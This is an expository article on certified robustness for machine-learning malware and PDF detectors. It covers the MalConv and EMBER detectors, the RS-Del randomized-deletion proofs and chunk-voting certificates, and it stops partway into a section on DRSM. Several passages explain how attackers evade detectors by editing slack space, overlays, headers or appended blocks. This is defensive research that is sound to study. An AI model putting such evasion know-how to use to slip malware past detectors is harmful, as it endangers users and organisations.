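# Certified and verifiable robustness for malware and PDF detectors

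## What does it mean to prove that a malware detector is robust?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a company's disks for ransom. Antivirus products increasingly use machine learning to recognise it, and attackers respond by editing their files until a detector passes them as harmless. Research on certified robustness seeks mathematical proofs, called certificates, that a detector's verdict on a given file stays the same under every edit in a stated set. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers and later adapted them to Windows programs and PDF documents.

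These detectors are mostly static, meaning they examine a file without running it. A dynamic detector runs the file in a sealed-off environment and records its behaviour. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that static analysis takes less time and equipment than dynamic analysis, and that some malware checks for a monitored environment and hides its behaviour there. Static analysis can also miss malware, because a program can keep its harmful part compressed or encrypted until it runs. No static method can classify every possible program correctly, as Anderson and Roth (2018) point out in *EMBER*, but a static detector can stop a malicious file before it runs.

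### The files and what a detector reads from them

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers. The first is left over from the DOS operating system, and modern Windows uses only two of its fields. Later headers give the target machine, the size of the code and the point where execution starts. A section table then lists the position and size of each section. The sections follow the table and are contiguous blocks that hold the code, data, icons and other content. Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed number, so zeros often fill the gap between one section and the next. These gaps are called slack space. The file may also have data appended after the last section, called the overlay, which the Windows loader (the part of the system that copies a program into memory) ignores. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020)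 describes this layout because attackers exploit its redundancies.

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects. Many are dictionaries, which pair names with values, and a value can be a reference to another object. A PDF reader starts at the root object and follows the references to the pages, the metadata and, in many malicious files, a script that runs when the document opens. Keeping only the shortest chain of references from the root to each object produces a tree, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. Every object then has a path, such as /Root/Pages.

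Some detectors take raw bytes as input. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard example, MalConv, a neural network that accepts about two million bytes. Its first layer replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers learned in training, because numerical closeness between byte values means nothing by itself. The same byte may encode a letter, part of an instruction or part of an icon. The next layer applies 128 filters to windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. This suits a format whose contents can appear in almost any order. The last layers turn the 128 numbers into a score. After training on two million files, MalConv correctly classified 94.0 per cent of one test set and 90.9 per cent of another, with malicious and benign files weighted equally.

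Other detectors work on a fixed list of features extracted from each file. Anderson and Roth's public dataset, EMBER, came with code that turns each PE file into 2,351 numbers, including header fields, section sizes, imported functions and the frequency of each byte value. Using these numbers, a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, caught 93.0 per cent of the malware while flagging fewer than 0.1 per cent of the benign files. MalConv caught 92.2 per cent at the same false-positive rate. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to 2,568 numbers, a subset of which also works for PDFs. Hidost, a feature set made for PDFs, has one yes-or-no value for whether each of 6,087 common paths exists in the file's tree.

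*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how raw-byte research has since moved on to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. But feature-based detectors are still hard to beat. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files, and the tree ensemble on EMBER features came first overall, though none of the 30 was a transformer.

### Evasion, and the limits of testing

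In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies a malicious file that the detector catches so that the detector classifies it as benign, while preserving the harm it does. Random changes to program code usually break the program, so attackers rely on functionality-preserving edits, which fill regions that the loader ignores, add content or move existing content around. A white-box attacker knows the detector's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The threat model specifies the permitted edits and the attacker's knowledge.

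Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the detectors they tested by changing roughly 2 per cent of the input bytes. Their experiments also show how a detector can look stronger than it is. All their attacks worked well against MalConv, which keeps the strongest responses regardless of position, so injected content can outweigh the original. A second network, by Coull and colleagues, preserves information about position, and only the attacks that shift content within the file worked well against it. A tester who had only the older attacks would have judged that network robust.

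Machine-learning defences have often been broken. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted for a leading 2018 conference months before it opened, and thirteen more defences soon afterwards. An attack searches through possible edits, so a failed attack rules out only the edits it tried. Ponte and colleagues, for example, allowed each of their attacks at most 500 queries to the detector. Huang and colleagues estimate that testing every edit of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10^308 queries. That is infeasible, so a guarantee has to come from an argument that covers all the edited files at once.

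### The certificate

Write f for the detector, x for a file and f(x) for the verdict on it. Let N(x), the neighbourhood of x, be the set of all files that the stated edits can produce from x. A certificate for x is a proof that

f(x) = f(x′) for all x′ in N(x).

N(x) often contains every file within some distance r of x, and the largest r for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius of x. Huang and colleagues use edit distance, the fewest single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Other methods limit the length of one overwritten block, or the number of subtrees that change in a PDF. The attacker's method does not appear in the equation, so Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power.

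Deterministic certificates involve no chance. Suppose a detector cuts a file into blocks, classifies each block separately and returns the majority verdict. If an edit can reach at most three blocks, it can shrink the majority's lead by at most six votes, so a lead of seven proves that no such edit can change the verdict.

Probabilistic certificates rely on sampling. Huang and colleagues' detector classifies many copies of a file, each with randomly chosen bytes deleted, and returns the most common verdict, adjusted by a threshold. Because there are too many possible copies to check, the procedure estimates the winning verdict's share from a sample, takes a cautious lower limit for the true share and computes the radius from that limit. The probability that the limit is too high, in which case the certificate may be wrong, is at most α, which the user sets beforehand. When the vote is too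 close, the procedure abstains. Sample size matters a good deal. Huang and colleagues draw thousands of samples, whereas Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, certify EMBER feature vectors from 50 altered copies each. With 50 copies, even a unanimous vote shows only that the true share exceeds about 93 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

All of these certificates are local, meaning that each covers only one file and its neighbours. A global property is a robustness statement that holds for every possible input. Requiring the equation above for every x would not give a useful detector. A chain of single-byte edits connects any file to any other, so a detector whose verdict never changed under a single-byte edit would have to give all files the same verdict. One solution, described in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025),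 is to let the detector abstain in a strip between the classes. Gimenez and colleagues instead fix a set of transformations open to the attacker and require, for all programs P and P′, that if these transformations can turn P into P′ and the detector flags P, it also flags P′. If the transformations only add content, they cannot undo one another, so a useful detector can still meet the requirement.

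A certification method is sound if it never certifies a file whose verdict some edit in N(x) could change. It is complete if it certifies every file whose verdict no such edit can change. Only a sound method gives a proof, and a probabilistic method is sound up to its error rate α. Completeness is desirable but computationally demanding. Some of the earliest methods used general-purpose logic solvers, and their combinatorial complexity has turned the field towards bounds that are faster to compute, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Such a bound typically covers more outputs than the detector can produce on N(x). If all of those outputs are "malicious", no edit in N(x) can change the verdict. If some are "benign", there may be a real evasion or the bound may just be loose, so a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the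 detector can be evaded.

### Ten files

An invented test set of six malicious files (M1 to M6) and four benign ones (B1 to B4) illustrates the usual measures. Radii are measured in edited bytes. One particular attack edits up to 128 bytes of each malicious file and does not change the benign files.

| File | Verdict on the clean file | Certified radius | Verdict after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
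| M1 | malicious | 200 | malicious |
| M2 | malicious | 150 | malicious |
| M3 | malicious | 60 | malicious |
| M4 | malicious | 20 | benign |
| M5 | malicious | none | benign |
| M6 | benign (wrong) | 40 | benign |
| B1 | benign | 140 | benign |
| B2 | benign | 12 | benign |
| B3 | benign | 10 | benign |
| B4 | malicious (wrong) | 80 | malicious |

Eight of the ten clean verdicts are right, so clean accuracy is 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is 25 per cent, or one benign file in four. Six verdicts are right after the attack, so accuracy under attack is 60 per cent. Certified accuracy, called verified robust accuracy in papers on PDFs, is the share of files that have both a correct verdict and a certificate at the chosen radius. Five files qualify at 16 bytes (M1 to M4 and B1), which gives 50 per cent, but only three qualify at 128 bytes (M1, M2 and B1), which gives 30 per cent.

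Suppose an attack changes at most 128 bytes per file, turning a file x into some x′ in N(x). If x has a certificate at 128 bytes, then f(x′) = f(x), so f(x′) is correct whenever f(x) is. The verdicts on M1, M2 and B1 therefore survive every such attack, including those not yet invented, and accuracy cannot fall below 30 per cent. Li, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, describe verification this way, as a lower bound on accuracy against any attack under stated conditions. The attack in the table gives an upper bound of 60 per cent, because the worst possible attack does at least as much damage. Worst-case accuracy at 128 bytes is therefore between 30 and 60 per cent. M3 accounts for part of this gap because its certificate ends at 60 bytes but the attack failed at 128, and we don't know whether a better attack would succeed or a better proof would cover the file.

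M6 also has a certificate, but its verdict is wrong. Cullen and colleagues emphasize that a certificate shows that a verdict is stable, and a stable verdict can be false. M6 might even be the product of an earlier evasion, and its certificate would look the same. In the laboratory, researchers know the true labels and exclude wrong verdicts from the count. A company that receives an unknown file doesn't know its true label, so a certificate alone gives the company no reason to trust the file.

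Certified accuracy, like clean accuracy, depends on the test set. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning site VirusTotal had at first missed. Their general detector scored a random malicious file below a random benign one 0.3 per cent of the time on the ordinary test set and 4.6 per cent of the time with these harder files. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a certified accuracy measured on easy files may not carry over to hard ones.

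### Which edits to cover, and for which files

Most certificates for image classifiers cover small amounts of noise, which suits images because a person won't notice if a pixel is slightly brighter. But the byte values in a file have no natural closeness, and the usual noise distances compare only inputs of equal length. Counting the positions that differ is also misleading, because inserting one byte at the start of a program shifts everything after it by one place. Nearly every position may then differ, although the edit distance is 1.

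Gimenez and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which also applies to edit distance. The victim never looks at a program's bytes, so a large edit serves the attacker as well as a small one, provided the program still works. They conclude that a realistic threat model should restrict the kinds of transformation but not their size. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of the attacker's effort, because many attacks repeatedly apply small local edits, and the distance grows with each round. This defence is fair for attacks of that type but much weaker where one easy operation adds a large block.

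Whichever distance one picks, N(x) will contain many files that no attacker wants, such as programs that crash or have lost their harmful part. The proof is still valid, because a verdict that is constant on all of N(x) is constant on the working malicious files inside it, and nobody has to identify those files. But the unwanted files make certificates harder to obtain, since a single broken file with a different verdict is enough to block one. If the radius is large enough for N(x) to include a real benign program, the detector cannot classify both files correctly and also have a certificate at that radius. Making N(x) too small is the more serious mistake, because a certificate does not cover edits outside it.

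Attackers want malware to pass as benign and seldom want benign files to be flagged as malware. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this as a problem in which only one "sensitive" class needs certificates. For malware, the requirement is that if f(x) is "malicious", then f(x′) is "malicious" for all x′ in N(x). Benign files need correct verdicts but no protection against edits. In the invented test set, B2 and B3 would then count as safe despite their small radii, and the guaranteed accuracy at 128 bytes would rise from 30 to 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues also regard the incentive to attack benign files as limited, though someone might want an antivirus product to block a competitor's software.

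With a one-sided guarantee, the defender can also lengthen the certified radii of malicious files by lowering the score at which the detector flags a file, but this raises the number of false alarms. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the extreme case, a detector that flags everything. It has an infinite certified radius on every malicious file and is wrong about every benign one, so a certified accuracy for malware means little without the false-positive rate.

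## How does deleting random bytes give an edit-distance guarantee?

RS-Del, a detector by Huang and colleagues, classifies a file by voting over copies that have each had most of their bytes randomly deleted. Although RS-Del only deletes bytes, its certificates also cover bytes that an attacker inserts or substitutes. If the attacker has changed only a few bytes, most of the copies contain none of them, and the proof derives a certified edit-distance radius from this fact.

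### The procedure

For a single file, the detector works as follows.

1. It goes through the file and deletes each byte independently with probability p. The surviving bytes close up in their original order. With p = 0.995, a file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250.
2. It makes 1,000 such copies and runs the base classifier on each. The verdict is "malicious" if the share of malicious votes reaches a threshold ν, normally one half.
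3. It makes 4,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that verdict. Reusing the first 1,000 would flatter the winner.
4. From this count it computes a lower limit for μ, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning verdict on a random shortened copy. The limit holds with 95 per cent confidence. If it lies below the threshold, the detector abstains.
5. It puts the limit into a formula that returns the certified radius.

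The formula uses only μ, p and ν, so any base classifier that can classify fragments will work. A classifier trained on whole files usually does badly on fragments, so Huang and colleagues trained MalConv, the raw-byte network, on shortened copies of files. A dynamic detector can't be the base classifier because a program with missing bytes generally won't run.

### Two easy cases

Suppose the detector flags a file x, and the attacker inserts k bytes to make x′. When the detector shortens x′, it deletes all k inserted bytes with probability p^k. What remains is then an ordinary shortened copy of x, which the base classifier flags with probability μ. Even if the base classifier flags none of the other copies, the malicious share for x′ is at least

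p^k · μ.

Now suppose the attacker deletes k bytes instead. Write μ′ for the malicious share of the edited file. When the detector shortens the original x, it happens to delete those same k bytes with probability p^k, and the result is a shortened copy of x′. The base classifier flags such copies with probability μ′ and flags the rest with probability at most 1. So μ is at most p^k · μ′ + (1 − p^k), and rearranging gives

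μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/p^k.

If μ were exactly 1, the attacker could delete any number of bytes without changing the result, because the base classifier would already flag every fragment of the file.

### The general case

The proof uses a longest common subsequence of the original file and an arbitrary edited file x′. This is the longest string of bytes that appears in both files in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For MALWARE and MAXWARES, it is MAWARE, which leaves out one letter of the first word (L) and two of the second (X and S).

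Let d be the number of unshared bytes in x, and i the number in x′. For any shortened copy of x that contains only shared bytes, keeping the same shared bytes of x′ gives an identical copy, so the base classifier gives both the same output. Let n and n′ be the lengths of x and x′ in bytes, and s the number of bytes kept. The probability of keeping exactly those bytes is p^(n−s) · (1−p)^s for x and p^(n′−s) · (1−p)^s for x′. The second probability divided by the first is p^(n′−n), which equals p^(i−d) for every s.

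The other copies of x contain at least one unshared byte, and their total probability is 1 − p^d. In the worst case the base classifier flags all of them, which leaves at least μ − (1 − p^d) for the copies that have partners. On the side of x′, the worst case is that the base classifier flags none of the copies without partners. Therefore

μ′ ≥ p^(i−d) · (μ − 1 + p^d).

Setting d = 0 gives back the result for insertions, and i = 0 gives the result for deletions.

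It remains to find the worst way to spend a budget of r edits. An insertion adds one unshared byte to x′ and a deletion adds one to x, but a substitution adds one to each while counting as a single edit. Replacing an insertion or a deletion with a substitution always lowers the bound, so the worst case is r substitutions, with i = d = r. The bound is then μ − 1 + p^r. The verdict survives if this is at least ν, and solving for r gives the certified radius:

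r* = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Because the bound rises with μ, the detector can put in the lower limit from its sample, and the certificate then holds with the confidence of that limit.

Proofs for smoothed image classifiers usually use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best possible test between two distributions, to find the exact worst-case base classifier. Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance and accepted a bound that may lie below the true worst case. This can make the certified radius too short, but never too long. The certificate applies to the exact vote share, but a deployed detector has to estimate that share for an edited file from another sample, so it might abstain or, by chance, give the wrong verdict on a file edited right up to the radius.

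### Some numbers, and a trap in the published table

With p = 0.995, ν = 0.5 and a perfect vote (μ = 1), the radius is log 0.5 / log 0.995, which rounds down to 138 bytes. With μ = 0.99, it is 134. The formula does not include file length, so the maximum radius is 138 bytes for both a small utility and a large installer. This maximum is roughly 0.69 divided by the fraction of bytes that survive deletion, so doubling it requires halving the fraction the base classifier receives. The other way to increase the radius is to lower the threshold ν. With ν = 0.05 and a perfect vote, the radius is 597 bytes.

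Radii for more restricted attackers follow from the same bounds. For p = 0.995, ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.99 they are:

| What the attacker may do | Guaranteed malicious share after k edits | Largest safe k |
|---|---|---|
| Insert only | p^k · μ | 136 |
| Delete only | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^k | 780 |
| Substitute only, or mix all three | μ − 1 + p^k | 134 |

The original paper's table of radii classifies edits by the operations that turn the edited file back into the original. Undoing an insertion takes a deletion, so the row labelled "ins" gives the radius for an attacker who only deletes bytes, and the row labelled "del" gives the radius for one who only inserts them. A reader who assumed the labels described the attacker's edits would conclude that the guarantee in this example covers 780 inserted bytes, when the proof covers 136. The rows that include substitutions all have the same formula, so the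 reversed labels don't affect them or the main results, which allow all three operations.

### Certified results on two sets of malware

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Windows programs. For Sleipnir2, they took malicious files from a public repository and benign ones from a Windows 7 machine on which they had installed more than 300 software packages. Its test set has about 7,000 files of each kind. VTFeed is a sample of files submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020, with about 14,000 of each kind in the test set. Files were labelled malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged them and benign if none did. For these measurements, they set the base classifier's cut-off to give a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent on the test files themselves, which is slightly more favourable than conditions in practice.

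| Deletion probability p | Ceiling on the radius (bytes) | Median radius on Sleipnir2 | Median radius on VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 6 | not tested |
| 0.95 | 13 | 13 | not tested |
| 0.97 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 137 | not tested |
| 0.999 | 692 | 688 | not tested |

The best-known figure is a certified accuracy of about 91 per cent at 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with p = 0.995. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial collection of hand-written detection rules on a sample of VTFeed and found that in 83 per cent of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could escape most of those rules with an edit of that size.

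In every row the median is at the ceiling or just below it. The one-byte gap at p = 0.995 comes from sampling. Even if all 4,000 copies agree, the lower limit on μ is about 99.93 per cent, and the formula then gives 137. So for at least half of the files the base classifier was almost unanimous, and the choice of p determined the radius. Certified accuracy at p = 0.995 therefore drops abruptly, from 91 per cent at 128 bytes to zero at 139, since no file can have a radius that large, however obviously malicious it is.

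The radii are tiny relative to the files. On Sleipnir2 at p = 0.995, the median radius is 0.056 per cent of the file's length, although it reaches 9 per cent for the smallest files. The radius is larger than the edits made by two published attacks that alter only a file's headers, but far smaller than those made by attacks that move code or add content.

It is surprising that a classifier can work from one byte in 200. At that rate a byte's neighbour almost never survives with it, so the base classifier can't be reading instructions, and a 500-byte window in MalConv spans about 100,000 bytes of the original file. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the copies used in the vote together contain far more of the file than any single copy does. This is right at p = 0.995, where about 99 per cent of the bytes survive in at least one of 1,000 copies, but at p = 0.999 only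 about 63 per cent do. The second is that these datasets may be easy, with signals such as file size or the frequency of each byte value that withstand heavy deletion. That is a reason to be cautious about expecting the same 91 per cent on other collections. The researchers never tried p = 0.995 on VTFeed, because strict terms of use kept the dataset off their computing cluster, and clean accuracy on it had already dropped by 12 percentage points at p = 0.99.

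### Lowering the threshold to protect malicious files

Lowering ν reduces the certified radius on benign files and increases it on malicious ones. With ν = 0.05, the detector flags a file if at least one copy in twenty is classified as malicious. An attacker therefore has to get more than 95 per cent of the copies classified as benign. Benign files need the same share to avoid being flagged, so a benign verdict is easy to overturn. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on Sleipnir2 at p = 0.995, adjusting the base classifier's cut-off for each ν to keep the false-positive rate at 0.5 per cent.

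| Threshold ν for a malicious verdict | Median radius, malicious files (ceiling) | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 137 (138) | 137 |
| 0.10 | 455 (459) | 20 |
| 0.05 | 578 (597) | 10 |
| 0.01 | 582 (918) | 1 |
| 0.005 | 506 (1,057) | 0 |

Lowering ν to 0.05 helps the defender with almost no drawback. The radius for malware grows fourfold, the detector still misses about 7 per cent of the malware, and the loss falls on benign files, which few people have a reason to attack. Below 0.05, the ceiling on the radius keeps rising but the radius itself stops growing, because the quantity inside the logarithm is ν plus the shortfall 1 − μ, and the shortfall dominates once ν is small.

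The shortfall also grows. The medians imply that the limit on μ for a typical malicious file falls from about 99.5 per cent at ν = 0.05 to about 95.6 per cent at ν = 0.01. This is probably because the false-positive rate is fixed. When a small share of malicious votes is enough to flag a file, the base classifier has to be stricter about each copy to avoid flagging too many benign files, so it also flags fewer copies of real malware.

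### Deleting whole instructions

The proof works for sequences of any kind of element, not only bytes. Huang and colleagues also ran the method on the output of Ghidra, a disassembler that recovers the machine instructions from a program's bytes. They treated each instruction as one element and each byte outside the code as its own element. The detector then deleted whole elements.

The median radii on Sleipnir2 were almost the same as before, for example 137 at p = 0.995, but they now count elements rather than bytes. Rewriting a five-byte instruction counts as one edit instead of up to five, so the same radius covers larger changes to the code. However, the distance is measured between two disassemblies. Because instructions vary in length, inserting a byte into the code can make the disassembler group the bytes after it differently, and a single edit to the file may then count as several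 edits to the sequence. The stronger guarantee therefore applies most clearly to attackers who replace instructions without changing the rest of the disassembly.

### Masking bytes instead of deleting them

Randomized deletion closely resembles a method for images. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hid a random selection of pixels from the base classifier and took a vote over many such copies. Their certificates cover attacks that change up to a certain number of pixels, each by any amount. The median certificate was 8 pixels on a dataset of handwritten digits and 16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 4 and 1 for a method from the same year that used random noise.

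Huang and colleagues adapted this to files as a baseline. The detector keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen bytes, K out of n, and replaces the others with a special "masked" value, so the length stays the same. The argument for r substituted bytes is the one above, except that the chance of hiding all of them is no longer p^r. It is the number of ways to choose K bytes from the n − r untouched ones, divided by the number of ways to choose K from all n:

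μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + C(n−r, K) / C(n, K).

This certificate covers substitutions only, because the masked copies of the two files no longer line up after an insertion or a deletion.

With equal fractions of bytes hidden, deletion had higher certified accuracy than the specialised method at every radius, even for the kind of attack that method was designed for. Huang and colleagues prove that deletion's bound is never the weaker of the two for a given μ, but the difference is negligible for files of realistic size. For a file of 250,000 bytes, with 137 substitutions and 99.5 per cent of the bytes hidden, the two probabilities are 0.5032 and 0.5031. The advantage must therefore come from the base classifiers. The one trained on masked files learned more slowly and ended with a higher training error, even after the researchers changed the training procedure to help it.

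The comparison also suggests that a better proof for deletion would probably certify little more. The masking bound is known to be tight, meaning that no proof could certify more from the same information. Deletion matches or beats that bound for substitutions, which are the worst case in the general formula. Larger radii will have to come from higher deletion rates or lower thresholds.

### Later work, mostly on text

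The same group next applied the method to text, deleting words instead of bytes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to more than two classes by using the runner-up's vote share as well as the winner's. With two classes, the radius reduces to the formula above with ν = 0.5. On five datasets of news, reviews and e-mail, the median radii were between 2 and 8 words at deletion rates of 80 to 95 per cent. Its table of restricted attackers has the same reversed labels for insertions and deletions.

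A fixed deletion rate suits texts of similar length and programs even less than texts. At p = 0.995 the base classifier sees about 50 bytes of a 10-kilobyte program and 10,000 bytes of a 2-megabyte one. The large program could afford to lose far more, and would get a longer radius in return. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length. In their experiments the rate for an input of length n is

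ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

so that the base classifier sees about k words of any long text, while short texts get the minimum rate p_min.

This breaks a step in the proof. If the attacker changes the file's length, the detector deletes from x and x′ at different rates, and the ratio between the probabilities of two partner copies depends on how many elements survive. The worst case is then no longer obvious, because the base classifier might flag exactly those copies that become less likely after the edit. AdaptDel, by Huang and colleagues, treats finding the worst case as a knapsack problem. Each copy is an item whose weight is its probability under x and whose value is its probability under x′, and the task is to reach the required total weight at the least total value. Sorting the copies by length solves this closely enough for a valid bound. The procedure then raises r one step at a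 time and checks every split of r into insertions, deletions and substitutions, this time counted from the original to the edited text. With a constant deletion rate, the result agrees with the older bound up to a term that is usually below 10^−7.

On a spam dataset, the mean certified radius rose from 5.0 words with the fixed rate to 6.3 with the adaptive rule, and to 12.4 with a version that tunes the rate separately for each band of lengths. On a dataset of unreliable news, the tuned version raised the mean radius from 4.9 to 10.7 words but lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. All four test datasets were text. Executables vary in length much more than e-mails, so adapting the rate to length looks promising for them. If the base classifier received about 1,250 bytes of every large program, the maximum certified radius for a 2-megabyte file would be roughly 1,100 bytes instead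 of 138. It is not yet known whether a malware classifier would stay accurate at such rates.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids sampling. It computes a limit on how much a single edit can change the scores of a convolutional network, a family that includes MalConv. Dividing the winning class's margin by this limit gives a certified radius after one run of the network, about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. The radii are very small so far. On a news-topic dataset, certified accuracy was 38.8 per cent at one edit and 13.9 per cent at two.

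In 2026, Giri and colleagues applied smoothing to Windows malware again, but in a different form that gives no edit-distance guarantee. They arrange a file's EMBER features into groups of about 50, set a fifth of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They use the vote over such copies to compute a radius, measured as the straight-line distance between feature vectors. In their worked example, 90 malicious votes out of 100 give a radius of 0.23.

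The formula for that radius comes from a 2019 proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which assumes noise on every number in the input. Here each feature reaches the base classifier unchanged in 72 per cent of the copies. If the classifier's decision depended on whether one feature exceeded a cut-off, a tiny change to that feature could reverse most of the votes while staying well inside the stated radius, so the radius is not a proven guarantee. The experiments do not establish robustness either, because the tool that Giri and colleagues used to rewrite malware had little effect on the unprotected detector, which still caught 99.80 per cent of the rewritten files, compared with 99.86 per cent with smoothing.

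## How does voting over byte chunks give a guarantee against inserted and overwritten blocks?

RS-Del's certificates cover edits anywhere in a file, but only up to a few hundred bytes. Many attacks add or overwrite a contiguous block of several thousand bytes. A detector that takes a majority vote over separate chunks of the file handles such attacks better, because a contiguous block can change only the votes of the chunks it touches. The resulting certificates can cover hundreds of kilobytes, but they depend heavily on where the attacker's bytes fall.

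### From random samples to fixed chunks

The method comes from image classification. In 2020 Levine and Feizi, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, adapted their random masking of pixels to an attacker who changes one small region of a picture, for example with a sticker on a road sign. Their base classifier receives a single block or column instead of scattered pixels, which lowers the chance of including an attacked pixel. In an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four pixels chosen independently include part of the patch 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a 2-by-2 block.

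The difference is much greater for long files. If an attacker overwrites 10,000 consecutive bytes of a 1 MiB file (1,048,576 bytes) and the base classifier reads 512 bytes at a time from random positions, more than 99 per cent of the samples contain at least one attacked byte. If the classifier instead reads chunks of 512 consecutive bytes from a fixed grid, the attack touches at most 21 of the 2,048 chunks, or about 1 per cent.

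Fixed chunks also remove the need for sampling. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 pixels of a 784-pixel image, so a detector based on random masks has to estimate the vote. An image 32 pixels wide has only 32 column positions, and Levine and Feizi classify all of them. The vote count is exact, so the certificate is deterministic and has no error rate α, which is why they call the method derandomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, its certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches was 57.6 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the previous method.

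Levine and Feizi use a column at every position, so their columns overlap. The malware detectors below use chunks that do not overlap, which reduces the number of classifications for the 1 MiB file from about a million to 2,048. The certificate is almost as strong, because a 10,000-byte block touches about 1 per cent of the chunks in both cases.

### How large a lead the detector needs

Let z be the chunk length in bytes, and let n_m and n_b be the numbers of chunks that the base classifier labels malicious and benign. The detector flags the file if n_m is at least n_b, so a tie counts as malicious.

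An overwritten block, or patch, of p bytes touches at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra chunk is there because the patch may start partway through one. A 512-byte patch that starts in the middle of a 512-byte chunk, for example, covers the end of that chunk and the beginning of the next.

The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the vote of every chunk the patch touches, even if the patch covers only one of its bytes. Each vote that the attacker turns shrinks the lead by two, so a malicious verdict survives every patch of p bytes if

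n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A benign verdict needs a lead of more than 2Δ, because it loses ties.

Appended content costs the detector less. It adds new chunks and leaves the old ones alone, except perhaps for the last chunk of the original file. A new benign vote raises n_b by one but takes nothing from n_m. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, therefore halve the required lead:

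n_m ≥ n_b + Δ.

This condition is one vote too weak when the new content starts partway through a chunk. Suppose a file of 1,124 bytes is split into two full 512-byte chunks and a third with 100 bytes, and all three vote malicious. For an appended payload of 1,000 bytes, Δ is 3, so the condition holds. But the payload fills the third chunk and creates two more, and if these three vote benign, benign wins by three votes to two. The benign count has risen by Δ, as the published proof allows, but the malicious count has also fallen by one, which the proof leaves out. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 fixes this. The correction is negligible for large files, and a payload that starts on a chunk boundary needs a lead of only Δ − 1.

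### One block or many small edits

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,048 chunks in the 1 MiB file vote malicious and 148 vote benign, a lead of 1,752. Δ can be at most 876 for a patch, which allows 875 × 512 = 448,000 bytes. It can be at most 1,752 for appended content, which allows 1,751 × 512 = 896,512 bytes. The file ends on a chunk boundary, so the missing vote in the published proof doesn't affect the limit for appended content.

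| What the attacker does to the example file | Largest edit with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Overwrites one block | 448,000 bytes |
| Appends one block | 896,512 bytes |
| Overwrites single bytes anywhere | 876 bytes |
| Inserts bytes near the start, with no realignment | none |

The third row follows from the same count. Each single-byte edit may change the vote of one chunk, so 876 edits in separate chunks can reduce the lead to zero, and one more could reverse the verdict. An attacker who can choose positions freely might need to change only 877 bytes, or 0.08 per cent of the file, even though altering a single block of 43 per cent provably cannot change the verdict. This is the worst case. In practice, one altered byte rarely changes a chunk's vote, and the program must still run after the edits.

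Between these extremes, the guarantee depends on the number of blocks. For several patches, Gibert and colleagues sum the values of Δ, so each additional patch uses up one more chunk. The example certificate still covers about 443,000 bytes in total with ten large patches, and about 244,000 with 400 patches. The formula is stricter than necessary for single bytes because it counts each as two chunks, although one byte can touch only one.

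The number of scattered bytes that chunk voting covers is small compared with the size of the blocks, but it compares well with RS-Del's number. With 512-byte chunks and a unanimous vote, chunk voting can exceed RS-Del's ceiling of 138 bytes (at a deletion rate of 0.995 and a threshold of one half) for files larger than about 141,000 bytes. RS-Del has the clear advantage in the last row of the table. One byte inserted near the start shifts every later byte relative to the chunk boundaries, so all the chunks may change, while RS-Del counts the insertion as a single edit.

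### DRSM: a fixed number of windows

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) applied derandomized smoothing to MalConv, the raw-byte network. It divides MalConv's 2 MB input into n equal windows, with n between 4 and 24, so each of the eight windows in DRSM-8 holds 256 KiB. The released code trains a separate network for each window position, so the network for the first window can specialise in headers.

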